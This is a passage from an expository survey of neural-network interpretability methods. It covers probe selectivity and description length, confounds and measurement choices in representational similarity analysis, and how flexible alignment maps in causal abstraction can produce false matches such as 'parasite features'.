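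One method charges for the probe's weights directly. Another sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe, and both of them train the same probe on it. They use that probe to encode the second block, train again on both blocks, and continue until Bob has all the labels. For K possible labels and a first block of t₁ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given a probe trained on all earlier blocks)

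If a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, it soon makes good predictions and the total stays low.

On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5 per cent on real tags and 91.9 per cent on random ones. The code lengths differed far more. Real tags took 85 kilobits and random ones took 470 when the code included the probe's weights, or 96 and 515 with the block method. Code lengths also stayed stable across ten probe designs, so Voita and Titov didn't have to search for the right size of probe.

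This partly answers the retina problem. A decoder that had to do most of the recognition itself would need many weights or many examples, and either would lengthen the code. But a short code doesn't show that the network groups things as the label does. A probe for "red" would have a short code even in Olah's example of a network with a separate neuron for each coloured shape.

Both methods belong to an earlier stage of the debate, when the main question was how powerful a probe should be. Researchers now argue more about whether a network uses what a probe finds and which alignment maps to allow. Control tasks remain a useful check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probe accuracy.

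*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to step-by-step reasoning in language models. Its probes had to predict which internal states from the reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it. The average margin was 0.28 in the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. (The score is the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one.)

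### Where the analyst enters RSA

Plain representational similarity analysis (RSA) trains no decoder, so the objection doesn't apply to it in the same way. The analyst chooses a distance measure and applies it to every pair of stimuli. This gives the "definite relation" that Newman asked for, and the resulting matrix may or may not match another one. In the comparison of monkeys and people, low-resolution copies of the pictures didn't produce the categories found in the inferior temporal cortex. A powerful decoder might have recognised many of the objects from those copies, but that information didn't produce a match in RSA because it was arranged differently.

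The analyst still makes assumptions. Baker and colleagues say that RSA and related methods are equivalent to looking for a "simple" mapping between two systems, and that what counts as simple reflects a view about which formats a system can use. The choice of distance measure reflects much of that view. If the analyst tries many measures and reports only the one that gives the best match, the relation is no longer fixed in advance and Newman's objection applies again. In the extreme case, the analyst could define a "distance" simply by writing down the table they wanted to find.

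Reweighting the units before calculating distances adds more freedom. In the two-unit code A from earlier, the first unit was on for cat and dog, and the second was on for cat and car. The first therefore separates animals from vehicles, while the second happens to separate names beginning with "c" from the other names. The table shows how well the squared distances correlate with each grouping under different weights:

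| Weight on first unit | Weight on second unit | Animals against vehicles | Names with "c" against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

The two hypotheses fit equally well with equal weights, and an analyst can make either one fit perfectly by changing the weights. But no choice of positive weights gives a positive correlation with a grouping of cat and truck against dog and car. An analyst who fits weights also has to test them on new stimuli, as with a probe. Even then, the match describes the reweighted system and leaves open whether the original network gives the units similar importance.

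The choice of stimuli limits which distinctions can appear. A matrix for cat, dog, car and truck can't show whether a network separates dogs from wolves. It also can't distinguish between features that always occur together in the pictures, and this problem also affects comparisons between two networks.

When the analyst compares a network with a hypothesis, the name of the concept comes from the hypothesis matrix. For those four pictures, the matrix for "animals against vehicles" has the same entries as the matrices for "born against built" and "has eyes against has wheels". All three give the same correlation, so the analyst can't use it to decide which name is right. Vilarroya gives a more extreme example, in which a scientist finds brain activity that occurs only with "things that weigh less than 125 g". Even if the correlation is perfectly reliable, Vilarroya says, the scientist also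 needs independent evidence that the category matters to the animal, such as an effect on its behaviour.

An analyst who compares two networks directly doesn't need a hypothesis matrix. But the comparison shows only that the networks arrange the same stimuli in similar ways, so it gives no basis for naming a concept.

### Reading a network without a key

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure how far a network's own structure determines what its parts represent. A string of bits is ambiguous because one program can open it as a picture and another as a sound file. Lässig defines ambiguity as

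H(I | R)

which is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the interpretation I when we know the representation R. If an output unit could equally well stand for any of ten digits, its ambiguity is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If its relations to the other units leave only one possibility, its ambiguity is zero.

Lässig tested this on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, which have one output unit per digit. He calculated the similarity between the incoming weights of each pair of output units, then shuffled the units so that their order no longer showed which digit each one stood for. To recover the labels, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten units and chose the one whose similarities best matched a reference matrix, averaged over five other networks with known labels.

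This method identified every unit correctly in all ten test networks trained with dropout on their hidden layers. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38 per cent of units correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, although the two kinds of network recognised digits almost equally well. With only two output units, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between two units is the same in both directions and so cannot be used to tell them apart.

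Lässig considers the objection that his method is an outside decoder. He replies that a file format is an arbitrary convention, whereas his method finds a pattern that recurs in separately trained networks. This is a good reply to Putnam, whose list for one rock would not work for another. But the reference matrix came from networks whose labels Lässig already knew. The similarities can show which unit in a new network matches the reference networks' unit for seven, but the label "seven" still comes from the reference networks. In Lutz's terms, the structure shows how the units are related without showing what they are.

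Lässig also acknowledges that he measured H(I | R, C), where C is context such as the type of network and its training data. He suggests that the context might be decodable too. In one test, a decoder used the output weights of networks trained with dropout to classify whether each had learned digits or items of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. However, it was choosing between two datasets that were known in advance.

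The networks trained without dropout recognised digits well, so their units for seven responded to sevens, but the relations among the output units usually weren't enough to identify which digit each unit stood for. Those relations came from only one layer of weights, and a method that used the whole network might do better. But in these networks, the clearest reason to say that a unit stands for seven is that pictures of sevens activate it.

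## Does a matching similarity structure show a shared concept?

Two systems can arrange the same pictures in similar ways without sharing a concept, or in different ways despite sharing one. A high similarity score can come from the choice of pictures, and a low score can come from differences inside a network that have no effect on what it does.

### Metal or vehicle

Suppose network V has a unit that outputs 1 for vehicles and 0 for everything else, while network M has a unit that outputs 1 for anything with a metallic surface and 0 for everything else. For a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, both units output 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two dissimilarity matrices are identical, although for a saucepan M's unit would output 1 and V's would output 0.

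More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help. With 50 furry animals and 50 metal vehicles, the matrices would still correlate at 1. The experimenter needs pictures for which the two features come apart:

| Added picture | Output of V | Output of M |
|---|---|---|
| Steel saucepan | 0 | 1 |
| Wooden rowing boat | 1 | 0 |

Adding the saucepan to the original four pictures lowers the correlation to 0.17, and adding the boat as well lowers it to −0.11. But two exceptions make little difference in a large set. With 45 animals, 45 metal vehicles, the saucepan and the boat, the correlation would be 0.91. An experimenter could therefore include the decisive pictures and still report an excellent match.

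In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call features like these second-order confounds. An ordinary confound, such as the snow behind the wolves, predicts the category, while a second-order confound also reproduces the distances between categories. In one of their example sets of pictures, balloons and light bulbs are alike in both shape and glossiness, and dogs differ from them in both.

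In their simplest demonstration, the stimuli are points on a plane. One system treats two points as similar if the straight-line distance between them is small, and the other does so if they lie in similar directions from the origin. Two clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1) are 9.9 units apart and their directions differ by about 76 degrees, so both systems separate them and the matrices correlate strongly. Clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8) are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction. Only the first system separates these clearly, so the correlation is low, although neither system has changed.

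### Networks that look for a pixel

Dujmović and colleagues then tried to produce the same effect in image networks. They trained an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the distances between the network's representations of the categories. Next they added a single pixel to every photograph, in a location that depended only on the category. They used a search algorithm to place the ten locations so that the distances between them matched the ordinary network's distances, with a rank correlation above 0.90. They also made one version of the collection in which the locations were unrelated to those distances and another in which the locations reversed them.

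Networks trained on photographs marked with a pixel classified them perfectly, but did little better than guessing when the pixel was missing, because they had learned to find the pixel and ignore the dog. The ordinary network did equally well with and without the pixel.

Even so, on marked photographs, the similarity score between the network with matching pixel locations and the ordinary network was close to the noise ceiling, and about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Networks with unrelated or reversed locations scored much lower, although they had also sorted the photographs perfectly into the same ten categories. Shared grouping alone therefore can't explain the high score.

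The researchers repeated the experiment with brain recordings as the target:

| Target | Pictures | Marker | Placement of the markers | Score with markers present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10 categories | One pixel | Copies the network's distances | Near the noise ceiling |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | 8 categories | 5-by-5-pixel patch | Copies the monkeys' distances | Not detectably different from ordinary networks (p = 0.38) |
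| Human inferior temporal cortex | 6 categories | One pixel | Follows the hierarchy of categories | Not detectably different from ordinary networks (p = 0.65) |

The p-values are from *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the supplement to an earlier version of the paper. They don't prove that the scores were equal. When the supplement compared all 3,200 individual pictures from the macaque study instead of category averages, the patch networks scored higher than the ordinary ones.

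The human comparison is the most worrying of the three. It used the 92 images from the earlier comparison of monkeys and people. The researchers placed the animate categories near one another, faces near faces, and so on, without fitting the pixel locations to the brain data. Networks with random locations scored significantly lower. Many natural features probably follow the same hierarchy, since cats and dogs are more alike in colour, texture and shape than either is like an aeroplane. A network that relied on only one of those features might therefore score well.

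### How much the pixel studies show

The brain comparisons have a weakness. The monkeys and people saw the pictures without markers, while the networks got their high scores on pictures with markers. The networks scored low on the unmarked pictures, so RSA would have detected the difference in an ordinary experiment, where both systems see the same pictures. The comparison between networks avoids this problem, but the researchers designed the pixel locations to produce a match and used only the five most typical photographs from each category.

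Dujmović and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that confounds explain any published result. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, provide some evidence of a naturally occurring confound. They examined Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Using the same macaque data as the patch experiment, they found that a good part of the networks' prediction scores came from the backgrounds of the pictures, not from the objects. Brain-Score's predictions don't use RSA, but similar backgrounds could also lower the dissimilarity that RSA measures between pictures.

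Someone who agrees with Churchland might reply that the pixel network and the ordinary network do represent the same things, because content is just position. But then the networks share content only when the photographs have markers, and a theory of content has to specify which photographs count. The supplement also gives an example from Fodor and Lepore, in which one person thinks of dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another thinks of them as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs have the same position in both spaces, but the two people think quite different things about them.

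A high score can also come from arithmetic alone. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that shuffling real neural data, so that responses no longer matched their stimuli, barely changed the standard CKA score. When there are many more units than stimuli, the diagonal entries in the formula can outweigh the rest. Two layers of 1,000 units that produced only independent noise for 92 stimuli would have a CKA of about 0.92. "Debiased" CKA corrects for this, and RSA avoids the problem because it leaves out the diagonal.

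### One function, many matrices

Conversely, a low score may not mean that the concepts differ. In an earlier example, tripling one unit's output and dividing the next layer's weight on that unit by 3 lowered the correlation to 0.56 without changing what the network did.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom of this kind there is in two-layer networks without nonlinearities. Such a network computes

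output = W₂W₁x

where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ holds the weights out of it. As with the word embeddings discussed earlier, we can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and build Q⁻¹ into W₂ without changing the output. But if H contains the original hidden activation vectors, the table of their dot products changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH. Rotations and reflections leave the table alone, because QᵀQ is then the identity matrix. Other choices of Q generally change it. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the outgoing weights cancel it.

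Together, these freedoms allow almost any similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues took a network that linked items to their places in a hierarchy and chose its weights so that the hidden vectors for the items formed the shape of an elephant. The network still did its task perfectly. They also altered a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for every training image stayed the same.

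Braun and colleagues proved that the matrix is unique for a given set of training data if the squared weights must have the smallest possible sum. For example, a single hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights might have to multiply to 1. Their squares add up to 2 if both weights are 1, but to 9.1 if the weights are 3 and 1/3. Minimising the sum therefore rules out stretching, but it still allows rotations, which don't affect the distances. A related condition, which minimises the hidden activity along with the outgoing weights, also makes the matrix unique. The two conditions usually give different matrices, so two networks can compute the same function, each satisfy a different condition, and still not match perfectly.

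They also randomly changed the networks' weights in ways that preserved each network's function. Correlations between constrained networks stayed fixed, but those involving an unconstrained network fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. RSA tracked function reliably only when the constraints forced a unique matrix.

It isn't obvious that real networks meet either condition. In the linear case, Braun and colleagues showed that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs requires it. Robustness to noise in the weights does require it, because such noise does more damage when the hidden activity and outgoing weights are larger. Training also tends to favour small weights, especially when it starts from small ones or penalises large ones. This may partly explain why Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks matched so well when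 they had the same inputs.

The elephants are deliberate constructions, and the mathematics doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything like them. A low score between two networks trained in the same way is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the elephants suggest. But to use it as evidence, a researcher needs some reason to think that both systems are under the same constraint, and such a reason is harder to find when comparing a network with a brain.

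Networks with different geometries can also have the same concepts, as Townsend's small face networks suggested. If the elephant network gives the same answer as its predecessor to every possible input, it would be odd to deny that it has the same concepts. Conversely, networks with identical hidden layers can perform different tasks, because their later layers can read out different distinctions.

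### Shifting the preferred angles

The matrix Q can be almost anything, including an extreme transformation, but *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* finds that a much milder one also causes trouble. Suppose four units encode an angle x, and each outputs relu(cos(x − θ)), where θ is its preferred angle. The preferred angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° in one network, and each is shifted by 45° in the other.

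| Stimulus | Original units | Shifted units |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

In the original network, all four stimuli are 1.41 apart, as in a local code. In the shifted network, neighbouring angles are 1 apart and opposite angles are 1.41 apart. RSA can't produce a correlation between the two sets of distances, because the original network's distances don't vary. Yet the shifted network responds to 45° exactly as the original responds to 0°. A weighted sum can recover the angle perfectly from either network, and any task that treats all angles alike can use either code equally well.

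The same thing happened in networks trained on images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. In each network, different units came to prefer different rotations, with the whole pattern of preferences shifted by a random amount. The larger the difference in shift between two networks, the lower their CKA (r = −0.91). The shift had no clear relation to how well a network reconstructed the images (r = 0.03).

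Large layers can avoid this problem. If the units keep the same breadth of tuning, the largest change that a shift can make to a cosine similarity falls from 0.5 with four units to 0.10 with eight and 0.004 with 40. But the effect returns if the units are more narrowly tuned, and in some experiments training left a layer of 15 units with effectively only four distinct preferences. The equivalence also holds only if the task treats all angles alike. A network that reads digits has to distinguish a 6 from a 9, so its preferences can't shift freely.

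### Measures that disagree

So far the score has depended on the pictures or on the network's internal freedom. It also depends on how the analyst measures similarity. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, applied seven measures to 35 image models, all trained on the same collection of photographs. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, and calculated how well each measure separated the families:

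d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / √(average of the two variances)

| Measure | How it compares two systems | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Compares distances | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Compares dot products | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up units, allowing partial matches | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotates or reflects one system to fit the other | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Predicts each unit from a weighted sum | 2.09 |
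| PWCCA | Finds weighted sums in both systems that correlate, and gives the important ones more weight | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Does the same after dropping minor directions, without the extra weighting | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit one system to the other, those that allowed more flexible transformations gave less separation. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used five of the measures to tell apart regions of the visual cortex in brain scans from four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs.

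A researcher could therefore use RSA to argue that two families of models represent images differently, or linear predictivity to argue that they are much alike. Wu and colleagues count strong separation as success, which makes sense for recovering model families or brain regions but does not test whether systems share concepts. Models from different families might all have the concept "dog" but arrange their activations differently. A measure that barely separates these families may be insensitive, or it may be detecting what they have in common, and Wu and colleagues do not settle which.

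Even the ranking of the measures depends on the test. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues judged measures by how well they reflect the anatomy of the cortex and found that first-order measures, which compare the responses themselves, did best. RSA instead compares the similarities among responses.

The choice of distance measure can determine whether RSA favors one hypothesis over another. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić discusses a study by Ramírez and colleagues of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. People saw faces at five angles, from one profile to the other. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single view, and the other was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as a face turned 45 degrees to the left or to the right. The single-view hypothesis fitted better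 when the analysis used correlation distance, but the two were indistinguishable when it used Euclidean distance.

The distances can disagree because correlation distance ignores the region's overall level of response and Euclidean distance does not. Grujičić argues that nobody has established which distance matters for recognising objects, so we can't use RSA to identify which mechanism a network and a brain share. That seems right as a criticism of current practice, but experiments could answer the question, for example by changing the overall level of response and checking whether recognition suffers.

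### What better practice can fix

Dujmović and colleagues want researchers to keep using RSA and to design experiments that deliberately vary the pictures to separate competing features, as with the saucepan and the boat. This works against any confound that researchers have thought of, but photographs have far too many features to test them all. Ten yes-or-no features already have 1,024 combinations, and some, such as furry trucks, hardly exist.

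Researchers with several candidate models can instead generate "controversial stimuli", pictures for which the models make different predictions. These pictures show which model fits a brain better, but they may not reveal a feature that none of the models uses.

They also suggest comparing a system with matrices that each express a definite hypothesis. For the six pictures above, an experimenter would calculate one matrix for "metal" and another for "vehicle", and see which fits a brain region better. The result is much easier to interpret than a match with a second complicated system. But the hypothesis that fits best may only be the best of the few tested, and its matrix still doesn't identify a single concept. For these six pictures, "things people sit in" would fit exactly as well as "vehicle".

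Researchers can also check whether the analysis would pick the right hypothesis by simulating data from each candidate and seeing whether the analysis identifies which one generated them. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes this as the gold standard, but adds that, for networks as models of the brain, such tests have mostly used noiseless network activations as the simulated data. Real recordings are noisy, so success in those tests may overstate how well the analysis works.

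Many defenders of similarity analysis also recommend reporting several measures. Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter that prediction and geometric comparison measure different things. A network's activity may predict a brain recording well even if the recording can't predict the network, whereas an RSA score is the same in both directions. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) is an example of careful current practice. It used RSA to compare networks with brains, then checked the results with regression models that could reweight the networks' features. It also chose each network's best layer on one set of stimuli and reported the score on another, so that a chance fit to the first set wouldn't inflate the score. This precaution would not remove a confound present in both sets.

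Wu and colleagues also combined their measures. Their method turns each measure's scores into a network of links between similar systems, then strengthens the links that several measures support. This raised d′ to 12.42 for the image models and 21.45 for the brain regions, far above any single measure. But a combined score doesn't show which property two systems share, and Wu and colleagues say researchers still need the individual measures for that.

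Using several measures together helps most when RSA gives a low score. If each system's activations still predict the other's on new stimuli, the systems probably hold much the same information in different arrangements, as the stretched networks do. Prediction in only one direction is weaker evidence. Braun and colleagues found that networks carrying a lot of irrelevant information predicted other networks well even when the two computed different functions. Regression also can't fully undo a shift in preferred angles, because no weighted sum of the original units exactly reproduces the shifted units.

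Extra measures don't help distinguish the metal and vehicle networks. The two units output exactly the same numbers for the original four pictures, so any measure calculated from those numbers will show a perfect match. The networks' outputs differ only for pictures like the saucepan or the boat.

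## How much of the work may the mapping do?

Distributed alignment search fits only rotations, which limits how much of a network's apparent computation can come from the analyst's mapping instead of the network. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible alignment map, which is far too permissive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with such maps, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it.

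### A map that works like a lookup table

The proof relies on five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation vector in any layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, there is some activation vector that makes the later layers give that answer.
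4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind large language models, meet the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random. The proof ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, and no two produced the same activation vector.

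The hierarchical equality task, in which a network must decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ, illustrates the proof. If each object is 0 or 1, there are 16 inputs, which we can read as binary numbers from 0 to 15. Suppose a network gives each input a different activation vector in a layer of two units. The analyst defines a map that sends the vector for input k to the point (k, k). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so the analyst can use either one, say the first, to represent any variable.

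Take 0, 0, 1, 1 (number 3) as the base input and 1, 1, 0, 0 (number 12) as the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (12, 3), which no input produces. Before the network can continue, the map has to turn this point back into an activation vector. Because no input uses the point, the analyst can choose almost any unused vector, including one that produces the answer they want:

| What the algorithm stores | Its state after the swap | Predicted answer | Vector the analyst chooses for (12, 3) |
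|---|---|---|---|
| The first object | Objects are 1, 0, 1, 1 | No | One that makes the network answer no |
| Whether the first pair match | Both pairs match | Yes | One that makes the network answer yes |

The analyst can fill in all 240 mixed points like this one in the same way. Both algorithms then score 100 per cent, although they give different accounts of what the network stores. The analyst has worked out the result of every swap in advance, and the network only outputs it.

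Chalmers objected to Putnam's rock argument that the labels covered only a single history. That objection doesn't apply here, because the lookup map gives the right result for every swap. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept that this is a stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built network for this task because the network violates the second assumption. It gives 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 the same activation vector, since both pairs match in each input. Using either input as the source must therefore have the same effect. But if the base is 0, 0, 1, 1, an algorithm that stores the first object predicts "yes" for one source and "no" for the other. No map, however complicated, can match that algorithm to this layer, because a map can't recover a distinction the network has discarded.

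### What learned maps achieved

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. A map learned from examples also has to work on swaps it hasn't seen, so Sutter and colleagues trained several kinds of map and tested them on new data. The simplest selected individual units, and the next simplest were rotations. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks. Each layer uses one part of the vector to calculate an amount to add to the rest, and subtracting that amount reverses the step.

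The first test used a small network trained on hierarchical equality. With rotations, the match to the two algorithms that store equalities got much worse in the third layer, as in the original experiments with distributed alignment search. This drop had seemed to show where the network combined the two relations, but it disappeared with non-linear maps, which gave a nearly perfect match in all three layers. Even in an untrained network, the most complex map reached a match of over 80 per cent in the first layer.

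The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduced two people and then had one give something to the other, as in "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to". The right continuation is "Ann". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

Only the two largest of the four models learned this task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. They also matched it to the two smaller models after training, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that activations in small models bunch together late in training, which would make it harder for a map to extract the necessary information.

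The untrained models break the theorem's fifth assumption, because they can't do the task. Applying a reversible map and then undoing it leaves an activation vector unchanged, so the map can't correct the model's answer to an ordinary prompt and can affect the answer only when a swap is made between the two steps. A model can therefore fail the task and still give the answer the test counts as correct after a swap, which strongly suggests that the correct answers come from the map.

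For the model with 410 million parameters, the results depended on both training and the complexity of the map:

| Map | Untrained model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Lower | Near-perfect |
| Linear | Lower | Close to perfect |

The model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, and the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to read this as support for linear encoding, but said they couldn't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

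### The algorithm that didn't fit

One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Follow-up tests suggest that this happened because the learned maps had limited capacity, not because the theorem is wrong. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it could memorise them and scored over 99 per cent on them, but when they used 1,280,000, it scored no more than 55 per cent even on the training examples.

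The trained network had also made the mapping harder. In its first layer, the closest activation vectors with different equality values were about 20 times as far apart as the closest vectors with the same two values. For the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. The network had almost discarded the objects' identities, so a map would have had to separate nearly identical vectors.

Geiger and colleagues say that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn these maps, and they take this difficulty as a sign of how contrived the maps are. Such networks did fail to learn the map for the algorithm that stores the first object, but they easily learned maps for the other algorithms. Practical limits on a map's size therefore rule out only some false matches.

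### Would linear maps be enough?

An unrestricted mapping can act as a lookup table, sending neighbouring vectors to unrelated places. The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. A rotation preserves distances, so neighbouring vectors stay close together.

The drawback of allowing only linear mappings is that networks may not encode every concept linearly. For example, some recurrent networks used the size of a vector to encode a symbol's position. Days of the week arranged on a circle needn't be a problem, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle and both coordinates can be swapped together. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model had stored a causal variable non-linearly, but most researchers have looked with linear tools, which would probably have missed any exceptions.

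Claims of non-linear encoding can also depend on how the analyst describes the variable. Li and colleagues reported a non-linear code for the state of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, but Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by labelling pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

Linear maps can produce false matches too, which is a more serious problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Adding a unit that records whether the subject is male or female would not change the model's behavior if no other part of the model used it. But an alignment map can still make it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

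To see how, let the idle unit be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let a second coordinate control the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". The analyst rotates these two axes by 45 degrees, copies the first rotated coordinate from the source to the base, and rotates back:

| State | Gender unit | Verb coordinate | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
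| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

After the swap, a difference in gender changes the verb, although the two are not connected in the model itself. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. An alignment map creates one by joining a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that changes the output.

This false variable is easy to detect. If the base and the source are both "the woman", the swap changes nothing and the model still outputs "is", but under the false rule it should output "are". A false variable that agrees with the model's ordinary outputs is harder to detect.

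### Reading in one direction and writing in another

The effect of swapping one coordinate under any invertible linear map is

new = base + (r · (source − base)) w

Here r is the direction along which the map measures the difference between the two inputs, and w is the direction in which it changes the base. In a rotation, r and w are the same vector of length 1, so the verb coordinate in the example can change by at most half the difference in gender. This maximum occurs at 45 degrees.

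Other linear maps can use different vectors for r and w, as long as r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5), the map would read only gender and change the verb coordinate by five times the difference in gender, so a small, irrelevant signal could produce a large effect.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a false match of this kind exists whenever two groups of inputs are far enough apart, relative to the spread within each group, and some other direction reliably changes the output. The map has to amplify the difference enough that swaps between groups change the output, but not so much that swaps within a group change it too. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

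The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map that mixed only two of the rotated coordinates. This was enough to make gender control verb number in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

### A carry worth seven

No researcher would propose that women take plural verbs, so that result is unlikely to mislead anyone. The team also studied a variable that researchers had taken seriously. In a 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues suggested that a language model doing addition might store whether there is a carry. When people add 38 and 25, for example, they carry 1 to the tens because 8 + 5 is 13. If the model stores this value, replacing it with the one from 21 + 14, which has no carry, should change the answer from 63 to 53.

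Mueller and colleagues had failed to match this variable to the Llama 3.1 8B model with rotations, although the model got over 99 per cent of such sums right. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, but three checks by Sutter and colleagues all suggest that it had found a parasite feature.

They tested whether maps of the same kind could make the same difference between inputs change the answer by amounts other than 10. The maps could make a carry worth any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. No method of addition makes a carry worth 7, so the maps' success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry.

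They also deleted the two directions that the map used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1. Language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this check alone wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the directions.

Finally, they moved activation vectors to many points on the plane formed by the map's two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other diagonal. When they repeated this with ordinary agreement in number between subjects and verbs, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

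Together, the checks are good evidence against this variable, but the model may still represent a carry non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues point out.

Another false match, in a test of sentiment, carried over to new words. Llama had to name the overall sentiment of sentences that described food or entertainment favourably or unfavourably. A map made the topic control the answer. Copying the topic from a sentence about a breakfast into one about a concert pushed the model towards "negative", even if both descriptions were favourable. On sentences with nouns and adjectives that weren't in the map's training data, these swaps made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other, on average. Success on new examples of the same kind therefore doesn't rule out a parasite feature.

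### The second circuit

Even without a trained network, it can be unclear whether a system follows an algorithm. The natural algorithm for hierarchical equality needs only three XNOR gates, which output 1 if their two inputs match and 0 if they differ. Two of the gates each compare one pair of inputs, and the third compares their results.

The second circuit that Geiger and colleagues describe is the machine mentioned earlier, which stores whether the first pair match (D₁) and the final answer (D₂). An XNOR gate computes D₁ from the first pair. A larger component computes D₂ directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂.

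Comparing D₁ with D₂ recovers whether the last pair match, so under a suitable translation, the second circuit implements the natural algorithm. Suppose all four objects are the same and we intervene to change "the first pair match" to false. According to the algorithm, the answer should change from yes to no. But setting D₁ to 0 doesn't change the output, because the output copies D₂. To get the predicted effect, we also have to replace the larger component with one that indicates whether the last two objects differ, which means building the missing comparison into the intervention ourselves.

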